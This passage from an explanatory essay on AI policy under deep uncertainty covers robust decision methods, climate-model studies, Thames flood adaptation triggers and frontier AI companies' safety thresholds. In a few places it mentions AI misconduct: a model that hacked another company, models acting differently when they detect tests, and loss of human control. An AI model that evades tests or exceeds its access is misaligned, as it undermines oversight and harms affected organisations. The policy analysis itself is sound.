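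5. They redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, and run everything again.

Suppose the researcher wants to know when monitoring would fail if AI advances explosively. She builds a toy model with two uncertain inputs. Warning signs appear between 0 and 24 months before a system becomes dangerous, and the government then takes between 0 and 12 months to order a halt. Monitoring fails if the halt comes after the system becomes dangerous. She spreads her simulated futures evenly over all the combinations, and monitoring fails in 25% of the futures.

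Analysts use scenario discovery to find a short description of those failures. One candidate is "less than 8 months of warning and more than 4 months of delay". About 88% of the futures that fit this description are failures (its density), and it includes about 78% of all the failures (its coverage). A stricter description, "less than 6 months of warning and more than 6 months of delay", has a density of 100% but a coverage of only 50%, so someone has to decide which description is more useful.

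Either description suggests a remedy. If the legislature approves the wording of a halt in advance, so that the government never needs more than 3 months to act, monitoring fails in only about 6% of the futures. The researcher would then look for other ways the new version could fail, such as developers hiding the warning signs, and add them to the model.

She could have found all this by hand because she had only two inputs, but real studies have too many for that. Helgeson describes a 2007 study of water management in southern California, in which David Groves and Lempert compared 24 strategies using a model with 16 uncertain inputs. They took the strategy that looked best under the state's own demand projections and ran it in 500 futures. They counted it as a failure in any future where another strategy would have been cheaper by more than a set amount.

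An algorithm found two groups of failures. In one, which Groves and Lempert called "Rapid Growth", the strategy added too little supply, and in the other, "Soft Landing", it added too much. The descriptions of these groups used only three of the 16 inputs: population growth, the cost of using water more efficiently, and how much water people would save without being told to. Together, the two descriptions covered 75% of the failures. A water manager can therefore understand most of what could go wrong by watching three numbers, without needing an opinion on the other 13.

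### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) summarises an early application of this approach to a question on which economists disagreed. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should fight climate change with a carbon tax alone, subsidies for energy-saving technology, or both. In a textbook economy, the tax is enough. But if people learn about a technology by seeing others use it, or if it gets cheaper as more people buy it, a subsidy might speed up adoption.

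Robalino and Lempert simulated a population of energy users with different preferences, whose choices affected the economy and, through it, one another's later choices. There were far too many combinations of inputs to test, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 plausible ones. They found the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and fixed the rest at their averages. Then they calculated each policy's regret in each future.

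The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the economy had either of the two departures from the textbook. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the better policy depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from the textbook. The combination was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. Two economists could therefore disagree about both probabilities and still recommend the combination, as long as both considered each probability at least moderate.

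### A hundred climate-economy models

The most thorough recent example also comes from climate policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining parts that other researchers had already published:

- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions
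- two models of how emissions warm the planet
- two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, which differ in whether removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale becomes possible after 2050 or only after 2100
- five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

For each of the 100 models, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were right. They then tested each of the resulting 100 candidate policies in every model, 10,000 pairings in all, and ranked the policies by minimax regret, which favours the option whose largest regret is smallest. They used probabilities for uncertain numbers within a model, but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves.

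The winning policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and below zero soon afterwards. Of the other candidates, the earliest reaches zero in 2040, but about 80% don't do so until after 2050, and 30% not until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated which policy does best on average if all 100 models are equally likely. That policy reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the winning one.

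Across all 10,000 pairings, peak warming averages 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C. Under the winning policy, the average is 2.2°C and the range is 1.8°C to 2.6°C. The averages are close, so most of the benefit is in avoiding the hottest outcomes. Each pairing's temperature is an average over many runs of one model, so single runs can be hotter.

The winning policy is so strict because emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. A policy that allows about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the optimum has about four times the average regret of one that allows 500 billion tonnes less, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so that losses accumulate, and from policies designed for a low-emissions scenario that then doesn't happen.

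A small invented example shows how such an asymmetry affects the choice. Say the best total is 200 billion tonnes in one model and 1,200 in another, and each billion tonnes too many costs 4 units of regret while each billion too few costs 1. For a policy that emits x billion tonnes, the two regrets are equal when

4 × (x − 200) = 1,200 − x,

which gives x = 400. If both mistakes cost the same, the answer would be the midpoint, 700.

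Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the switch from maximising expected outcomes to avoiding regret. Their own results make this doubtful. When they ranked the 100 candidates by average regret rather than largest regret, the top policy also reached zero in 2050. But minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable scores don't depend on which policy is chosen. In the table for the AI bill, with equal weights, the halt, monitoring and light rules have average scores of 50, 67.5 and 45 and average regrets of 35, 17.5 and 40, so each pair adds up to 85.

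So the candidate with the lowest average regret and the equal-weight policy follow the same rule, yet they reach zero emissions nearly thirty years apart. The most likely explanation is that Rennels and colleagues picked the first from their 100 candidates and had the computer design the second from scratch. A path designed from scratch might also have had a smaller maximum regret than the winning candidate, but they didn't look for one. The 2050 date therefore depends on which candidates they included, though their evidence that emitting too much is the worse mistake does not. Someone who borrows the method for AI should include compromise policies among the candidates, as well as the policy that does best under each framework.

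Rennels and colleagues list other limits. None of their policies adjusts to new information, even though governments will learn a good deal by 2050. They could choose from only a few published models of the cost of cutting emissions. When they gave future welfare less weight, most of the policies became less strict, but the winning policy was still strict and the asymmetry remained.

### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

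People turn to these methods because they don't trust their probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a policy that is best according to someone's best guess may be terrible according to other estimates that fit the evidence just as well. They also object that several of the rules for imprecise probabilities let one extreme estimate override all the others, either by permitting an option because a single probability in the range favours it or by ruling one out because of its worst expected value. A robust policy should do well under most of the estimates.

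But "most" requires a way of counting futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether that brings probabilities back in. In the toy model, monitoring failed in 25% of the futures. If the researcher includes warning periods of up to 48 months instead of 24, the figure drops to 12.5%, though she has learned nothing about AI and hasn't changed the policy. She spread her futures evenly, which treats every length of warning as equally likely, and 25% is the probability of failure on that assumption.

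Leonard Savage pointed out a similar problem with counting probability estimates instead of futures. If the researcher gives equal weight to the estimates 0.3 and 0.7 for explosive progress, and treats the weights as the chance that each estimate is correct, her probability for explosive progress is 0.5, which is the kind of single number she said she couldn't justify.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, based on a view the philosopher James Joyce defends. On this view, the correct response to vague evidence is the whole range of estimates, and none of them is the true one. The weights then measure how much of the range supports a policy, not the chance that any estimate is right, so the researcher can't use them to calculate a single probability.

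Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, for two reasons. Writers on Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Analysts also usually count futures, not estimates, and since exactly one future will happen, weights on futures look very much like probabilities.

I think the objection succeeds against any claim that a policy "works in 94% of futures", because that figure is in effect a probability that nobody has defended. The objection is weaker against scenario discovery. For example, monitoring fails when the government takes longer to act than the warning lasts, however many simulated futures have a short warning. Rennels and colleagues avoid counting in their main ranking by using the largest regret, which stays the same when they add copies of a model, though one new extreme model can change it.

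### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge is to Robust Decision Making's usual search for "acceptable" policies, meaning those that do well enough in many futures. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed a rule that gives robustness just as much weight but selects the best option, defined as the one that ranks first under the largest share of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why anyone should settle for a policy that is only good enough.

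They answer by comparing the probability assignments to voters. Suppose 60% of them favour a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. Starr's rule picks the combination. If someone then splits the combination into two versions, one with a slightly larger subsidy, and each gets 30%, the tax alone wins with 40%, even though most voters like it less. If each voter instead approves every option that is good enough, those who like one version will normally approve the other too, and the split does no harm. This matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any proposal into as many versions as they like.

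The defence works only if "good enough" means a fixed level, but analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually define it as low regret. Suppose the researcher accepts any policy whose regret is at most 30 under each framework. Monitoring passes, with regrets of 15 and 20. When the industry group proposes its subsidy scheme, the second regret rises to 40 and monitoring fails, even though nobody has adopted the scheme. With a fixed pass mark of 60 points, monitoring would pass both before and after the proposal, because its scores stay at 65 and 70.

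Lempert and his colleagues prefer to measure regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for passing up a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad think the problem with added options matters much more than this. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, yet no policy would have any regret if a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have stopped it.

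A fixed pass mark also lets a researcher with incompatible frameworks avoid deciding how many lives a unit of freedom is worth. She can set one mark for lives under the rapid self-improvement framework and another for freedom under the slow diffusion framework. But the result depends on where she sets the marks. If both are 70, each of the three policies passes under exactly one framework, so the rule doesn't favour any of them.

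Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the matter, since another voting rule with no pass mark might do better than approval. We can't settle it from experience yet either. Existing studies cover how people use these tools and what they think of them, but nobody has been able to observe the long-run results of decisions made with them.

### Who chooses the models?

In Helgeson's view, these methods mainly help people frame a decision, and framing accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. Scenario discovery divides up the possibilities, and redesign produces new options. Often that leaves only a short list and some informal discussion. Robust Decision Making frequently gives no verdict, which answers the critic who suspects it is one more framework with its own verdict on AI. The importance of framing also gives whoever sets up the study a lot of influence.

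Analysts have to pick one policy whose failures they study first, and they then see every alternative in terms of those failures. Groves and Lempert's "Rapid Growth" description is a useful warning about their starting strategy, but that strategy still met its goal in 39% of the futures that fit the description. Helgeson suggests that analysts can repeat the study from other starting points. Small changes in the goals also matter. Julianne Quinn and colleagues looked for operating rules for four reservoirs in Vietnam that balanced electricity, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi, and slightly different statements of the problem gave them significantly different short lists of rules.

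Planners sometimes choose models based on what is available. Rennels and colleagues included five estimates of climate damage but took both versions of the cost of cutting emissions from the same earlier model, because few others would fit into their program. They also had to adjust the estimate that produced their highest regrets. Over several centuries, it gave cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gains of thousands of times their normal income, so they capped the gain at five times, a reasonable limit but not one the data determined.

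Forecasters have modelled how AI might speed up AI research, and economists have long modelled how technologies spread. It is much harder to simulate people gradually losing influence over their institutions. Planners who choose models by availability could therefore easily leave out this gradual disempowerment, and would then call a policy robust without having tested it against that danger.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and having experts, decision-makers and the public work out robust policies together. He argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty often undermines trust. Broad participation should help planners notice what their models omit, since someone who worries about disempowerment can ask why no model includes it, but it can't produce the missing model.

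Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that a model can't justify telling society what to do. They say analysts should use one to find a mechanism that people can understand and test without the model. On this view, the useful result from Rennels and colleagues would be that permanent damage to growth makes delay expensive, and the date of 2050 would deserve little weight.

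### How far the methods have reached AI policy

So far, AI policy work has drawn on the ideas behind these methods more than on the computer simulations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public institutions shouldn't rely on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030, and proposes conditional controls that officials revise regularly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's work on Robust Decision Making. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, a tutorial called *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* introduces policy researchers to the simulation methods.

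A 2026 proposal describes an open-source model that AI policy groups could adapt to test their plans in tens of thousands of futures. Its author had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts, but no exploratory computational modelling of this kind. Since then, no published study of AI policy appears to have done what Rennels and colleagues did for climate.

A model that could test the licensing bill would have to represent at least:

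- how fast AI capabilities grow, and how much AI speeds up its own development
- how quickly companies, governments and armies put new systems to use
- how well developers can control those systems
- how attacks and accidents cause harm, and how well defences limit it
- how governments, companies and voters react to the policy and to one another
- how much influence people keep over their economies and governments.

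Such a model would represent some disagreements as a single number. Suppose capabilities take 12 months to double, and each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take a little over three years. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead, they take about sixteen years. The researcher could test the bill at both values, and at any value in between, without believing either.

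Other disagreements wouldn't fit in a single model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single quantity called capability exists, so a model with a parameter for it assumes they are wrong. The researcher would need a separate model for each framework and a way to compare their results. Climate researchers have an easier task because climate models and damage estimates share a few measurable quantities. Any damage estimate can use the temperature from any climate model, but AI has no agreed equivalent of temperature.

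Climate researchers can also check their models of warming against a long record of observations. But Rennels and colleagues found that their results depended mostly on the damage estimates and on the scenarios for population, growth and emissions, where experts agree least. A model of AI risk would consist almost entirely of parts as disputed as these. It would have to predict how people respond to machines that don't exist yet, and a government or a rival might act differently after reading the results.

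More detail wouldn't necessarily help. Elder and colleagues calculate that with 15 independent uncertainties, each following a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one turns out more than two standard deviations from its average, which would be unusual for any one alone. Sixteen inputs with three possible values each give about 43 million possible futures. The decisive input may also be missing, as solar power largely was from energy projections at the turn of the century.

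These difficulties count against one large model of AI risk more than against small models of particular questions. The toy model of monitoring does not predict when dangerous systems will arrive, but it identifies two quantities the legislature should care about: the length of the warning and the time the government needs to act. People who expect explosive progress will guess a shorter warning than people who expect slow diffusion. But both can check how long the government would need to order a halt, and the government can shorten that time before anyone knows who is right.

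## Can a plan commit now and change when the evidence arrives?

The climate policies that Rennels and colleagues tested couldn't change course, but a legislature can take a first step now and decide in advance which evidence would make it switch to a different policy.

In the early 2010s Dutch water researchers turned this idea into a method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making look for the conditions that would make a policy fail, and this method adds a plan for what to do as those conditions approach:

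1. Planners choose a first action and state what it has to achieve.
2. They work out the condition under which it would stop achieving that. They need forecasts only to estimate when the condition might arrive.
3. They map the actions that could follow, and note which later actions each one would rule out.
4. They choose something to monitor and set a trigger, an observable condition on which the plan changes course, early enough for the next action to be ready in time.

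People with different forecasts can often support the same plan. With a flood wall, for example, they have to agree on what sea level it can withstand, but not on when the sea will reach that level.

### London's flood defences

In central London, walls along the Thames hold back ordinary high tides. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, shuts out storm tides. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan to upgrade these defences in stages as the sea rises. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, reports that 1.42 million people depend on the defences.

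*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the condition for each upgrade. The "thousand-year level" is the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above the standard zero on British maps.

| Condition | What has to be ready before then | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-year level at Southend, near the sea, passes 5.24 m | Walls below the barrier 0.3 to 0.6 m higher | 2040 | 2040 |
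| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Walls above the barrier 0.5 m higher | 2065 | 2050 |
| Thousand-year level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | Improved or new barrier, and walls below it another 1 to 1.5 m higher | 2070 | 2070 |
| Barrier again closes 50 times a year | Walls above the barrier another 0.5 m higher | 2100 | 2090 |

The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, the agency can leave the gates open on more tides.

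When the Environment Agency revised the plan in 2023, it moved several dates but kept the heights. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, London still needs an improved or new barrier by 2070, but the agency now has to choose the design by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave time for planning and approval. It also raised the planning time for the walls below the barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15. So some of what the agency learned in the first decade was about how long it needs to respond, rather than about the sea.

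The agency doesn't have to pick a barrier yet. *An adaptation pathway in action* favours a barrier with locks if the sea rises quickly, because it can close on many ordinary tides and still let ships through. If the sea rises slowly, a barrier that closes only for storms is better. In 2012 the agency had two favourites, but its later review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer than it had thought. If it had committed to one of them then, it would have ruled out alternatives that now look competitive.

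Waiting costs money, though. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until the agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an area where demand for land is very high. If somebody else builds on a site first, the agency loses that option.

### Setting the trigger early enough

The trigger has to come early enough to complete the response before the danger point. On the Thames, choosing and building a barrier takes about 30 years. The sea in the estuary rose 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise about 11 cm in 30 years, so a trigger based on sea level would have to be at least 11 cm below the danger point. If the rise sped up to 10 mm a year, the gap would have to be 30 cm. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* puts the decision earlier still, because planners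 have to allow for the sea rising faster than their best estimate.

AI capabilities have tended to multiply instead of rising by a fixed amount each year. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals,

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−response time / doubling time).

If a law takes 18 months and a capability doubles every six, three doublings happen while the legislature works, and the trigger belongs at one eighth of the dangerous level. Imagine that the danger starts when AI systems can complete projects that would take a person 640 hours. The legislature has to start work when they can complete projects of 80 hours. (The rule needs a quantity for which "twice as much" means something. Hours of work will do, but a percentage score on an exam won't.)

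Testing also takes time. If developers test every six months and each round takes three months, up to nine months can pass before anyone knows that a model has reached the trigger. The whole response then takes 27 months, and the trigger drops to about 1/23 of the dangerous level.

People who expect rapid self-improvement will want a lower trigger than people who expect slow progress. If capability doubles every 12 months, a law that takes 18 months to put in place can be triggered at about a third of the dangerous level. If instead the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, six doublings fit into 18 months, so the trigger has to be below 1/64 of the dangerous level. Even infinitely many such doublings would take only 20 months in total, so a law that needed 21 months would come too late however high the dangerous level was.

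A trigger can also be set too early. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* defines "on time" as early enough to prevent avoidable damage but late enough not to waste money. An AI system at one eighth of the dangerous level may be harmless, and progress may stall there. Legislators would have to impose costs on companies because of a danger that nobody has seen.

It is better to shorten the response time. If the legislature passes the law now but leaves it dormant, and an agency needs only three months to bring it into force, the trigger can be raised to about 70% of the dangerous level. The legislature can then wait much longer before using the law, and it will have better evidence by then.

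### What it is worth to keep options open

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later. The scores for the three AI policies illustrate how large it might be. At even odds between explosive and slow progress, the halt averages 50 points and light rules average 45. If the government could wait to choose until it knew which framework was right, it would get 80 in one case and 90 in the other, or 85 on average. The option to wait would be worth 35 points, the difference between that average and the halt's.

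Monitoring scored 65 and 70, an average of only 67.5, because warnings are imperfect and monitoring costs money. The government would get roughly these scores from a system that loses 7 points to running costs, catches 90% of real dangers in time, and triggers an unnecessary halt in 19% of the cases where AI spreads slowly.

These gains disappear if the later choice is no longer available when the government needs it. Suppose that while the government watches, a company publishes the weights of a very capable model, which reduces the value of a later halt from 80 points to 10. Even with perfect warnings, waiting is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50, the same as halting at once.

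Delay can be irreversible too. If the Environment Agency hasn't chosen a design by 2040, it probably can't have a barrier running by 2070, even if nobody decided against one. A halt to AI development also has effects that lifting it won't undo, since patients who die while researchers wait for a useful tool don't benefit when it arrives. Dewey's policy experiments needed somebody able to stop them, and an adaptive plan needs somebody able to stop each step on the map, including doing nothing.

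Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this thinking to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND. They argue that the United States should seek to avoid strategic disaster whichever course artificial general intelligence takes, and leave its leaders as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win a race to the technology or restrict the pace of progress. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, modeled on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

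This strategy suits someone who is unsure how fast AI will move, but it isn't neutral between the frameworks. Kokotajlo thinks an unrestricted intelligence explosion would probably end with people losing control, which would leave leaders with no options. On his view, a strategy that doesn't restrict the pace gives up the most important option.

### Triggers in company safety policies

AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies. Most are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise tighter security for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

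Anthropic's first policy applied a version of the timing rule by including a sixfold buffer for growth between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence using its current techniques.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and explained what had gone wrong (Anthropic, 2026). The company had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer claim that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened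 the case for other companies and governments to act. It also concluded that it might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone.

Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy included a commitment to pause development. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on public goals that the company grades itself against. A later clarification states that Anthropic remains free to pause. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

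Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) handles timing more explicitly, setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the thresholds. But it can also wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, on the grounds that it can't always foresee what such a model will require. That uncertainty is reasonable, but an early warning is of limited use if Google hasn't prepared a response.

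OpenAI had to respond to its own highest threshold in August 2026. Its policy defines two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version didn't yet specify what the company would do at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that level for a coming model, Astra. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

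OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company still planned a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did and set back its research considerably. But the pause came after an OpenAI model had hacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, so the damage came from a model that OpenAI hadn't placed at the Critical level. That threshold was too high to give a warning, at least for accidents inside the laboratory.

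The Thames planners change their dates but keep their threshold heights, while AI companies also revise their thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development and twelve include a procedure for updating the policy. Some revisions are improvements, such as Anthropic's clarification in April 2026 that its threshold for AI research refers to a doubling in the overall pace of progress, not in researchers' productivity. But a company that writes the threshold, runs the test and can amend both has an interest in finding that its model falls below the threshold.

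### Responses that depend on other companies

Competition weakens triggers further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That may be sensible for one company, since withholding a model achieves little once a similar one is available. But if every company has such a clause, a release by the least careful one gives all the others grounds to follow.

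*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a public registry to deal with this. AI developers, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file plans for a shared list of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and might find, for instance, that three companies all intend to rely on the same small team of outside specialists during a cyberattack. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met.

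The argument draws on experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the disaster threshold lies, they contribute too little, even if they all want to cooperate, because each expects less from the others. Companies that can read one another's plans have less reason to assume the others will do too little. Nobody has yet tried a registry of such plans for AI, and companies have reasons to resist one, since a published trigger reduces their freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

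### Triggers that suit one framework

A capability threshold makes sense if danger comes from what a model can do, as in the rapid self-improvement framework, where the critical event may happen inside a company before the public has used the model. It fits the slow diffusion framework badly, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm depends on where people deploy AI and how well they defend themselves. They would learn more from counting the power companies that let AI systems operate equipment without approval, since a weak model with that much authority could be more dangerous than a strong one that only answers questions.

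The choice of criteria can exclude a framework before anyone measures anything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 policy covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment might be severe and irreversible, but it has no accepted measure, so it would probably not qualify. Companies also disagree about which capabilities to include. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its rules for users. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind had added a critical level for models that could manipulate people at scale.

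A pluralist could set one trigger for each framework and act when any of them is met. The triggers could be a capability level, a count of serious incidents, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. This protects against more dangers than a single trigger would, but it produces more false alarms. If each trigger has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 27%. She can limit the harm from false alarms by matching each trigger to its own response, so that a jump in incidents leads to spending on defences rather than a halt in training.

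### Measurements that could separate the frameworks

A trigger determines when people should act. A measurement could also show them which framework to trust, but only if the frameworks predict different results for it.

One possible candidate is the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided. Suppose a company's AI agents finish 50% of the research tasks that staff give them, up from 25% six months earlier. Staff would probably choose tasks they expected the agents to manage, so the agents' share of all research tasks would be lower.

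Such an increase would be impressive, but it would do little to show which framework is right. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. At 95% it would go 20 times as fast. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement would think the share was on its way to 95%, while someone who expects slow diffusion would think the remaining tasks, or the wait for experiments and computing power, will hold research up.

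Bayes' rule shows how much a weak or strong indicator should change a probability. The researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 for rapid self-improvement, or odds of 1 to 4. If a rise from 25% to 50% had an 80% chance under that framework and a 50% chance under slow diffusion, her odds become 0.8 to 2, and her probability rises only to about 0.29. A stronger indicator would be finding that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed since AI took over much of the research. If that had a 60% chance under rapid self-improvement and a 10% chance under slow diffusion, her odds, starting again from 1 to 4, become 0.6 to 0.4, and her probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

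She should therefore track the pace of progress alongside the share of tasks. She could also measure how long hospitals and banks take to reorganise around a new capability, and whether losses from cyberattacks grow faster than defenders can patch their systems. She would learn little from either about gradual disempowerment. For that, she would need to know whether governments become less responsive to voters as taxes on AI replace taxes on wages. Tests of the models themselves are less reliable if models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

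The indicators work best if each camp writes down its predictions beforehand. Otherwise both camps can interpret almost any result as consistent with their own view, as they do with benchmark scores.

### Should governments wait for firmer evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives.

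Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and other researchers put more weight on the first mistake. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they argue that policy should follow a scientific understanding of the risks and of what reduces them. Governments should know how much danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A rule aimed at the wrong danger costs money and can leave people believing they are safe.

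Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence favours some risks over others. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than unprecedented ones. Casper and his co-authors also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. The paper recommends that the first AI laws produce evidence, for instance by requiring developers to document their models, let outsiders examine them and report incidents.

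The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, not that it is wrong. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence when there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and there is nothing comparable for an AI takeover. The point about disclosure is stronger, because it makes little sense to wait for evidence that companies have no duty to release. Bommasani and his colleagues also want more transparency, and they recommend deciding in advance which policy should follow each finding. This is close to an adaptive pathway.

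The two groups still disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives, and the timing rule suggests that the answer depends on the measure. Waiting is reasonable when a government can finish its response after the evidence arrives and before the harm occurs. A legislature can wait until next year to add rules on hospital software, with little harm from the delay. But it can't respond once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, so waiting for proof there means accepting the risk.

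The researcher could therefore advise the committee to split the bill. One part would ban publishing the weights of the most capable models for two years, unless the legislature renewed the ban. The other would require a licence for training, but would not take effect until a trigger was met. If the ban expired, companies could publish the weights they had withheld. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that defenders lose two years of access while attackers get similar models from abroad within months. But the expiry date would at least put the burden of producing evidence on those who want to renew the ban.

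## Do people with opposed pictures of AI agree on what to do?

The split bill could pass even in a legislature whose members disagree about AI, because they could vote for it for different reasons. A member who expects rapid self-improvement could support the ban on publishing weights because it gains time, and one who expects slow diffusion could tolerate the ban because it expires.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes three forms it can take:

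- People agree on a general principle but not on what it implies. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, yet they disagree about abortion.
- People agree on a mid-level rule but not on its basis or its application. They may think a government can restrict speech only if the speech poses a clear and present danger, without agreeing why, or whether a particular Ku Klux Klan speech qualifies.
- People agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it, but not on any deeper theory. Some want to protect endangered species for nature's own sake, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

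Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular results, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and rarely share a philosophy. His example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had data on how small changes in a sentence affect crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving.

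Such agreements make losing easier to bear. Sunstein writes that if judges avoid grand theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win another time with the same convictions. But agreement doesn't make a decision right. If past judges were prejudiced, the commission wrote their prejudice into its guidelines. Legislators dealing with AI also can't easily copy the commission, because they have hardly any past practice to average.

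Sunstein also makes his strongest claims about courts. A legislature can act on a large theory, as American legislatures did during the New Deal. The researcher can therefore look for agreements of this kind, but she need not limit her advice to them.

### Present harms and future harms

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy researchers, proposed using incompletely theorised agreements to handle a dispute in their field. Some of their colleagues work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Others worry more about future systems that could threaten human survival. Stix and Maas argue that the two groups should set this disagreement aside when nobody can settle it soon and a shared problem needs attention now.

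They suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and rules against opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. The two groups have different reasons for cooperating in each area. On publication, one group fears that criminals will exploit new language models, while the other fears that somebody will eventually develop a far more dangerous system in the open.

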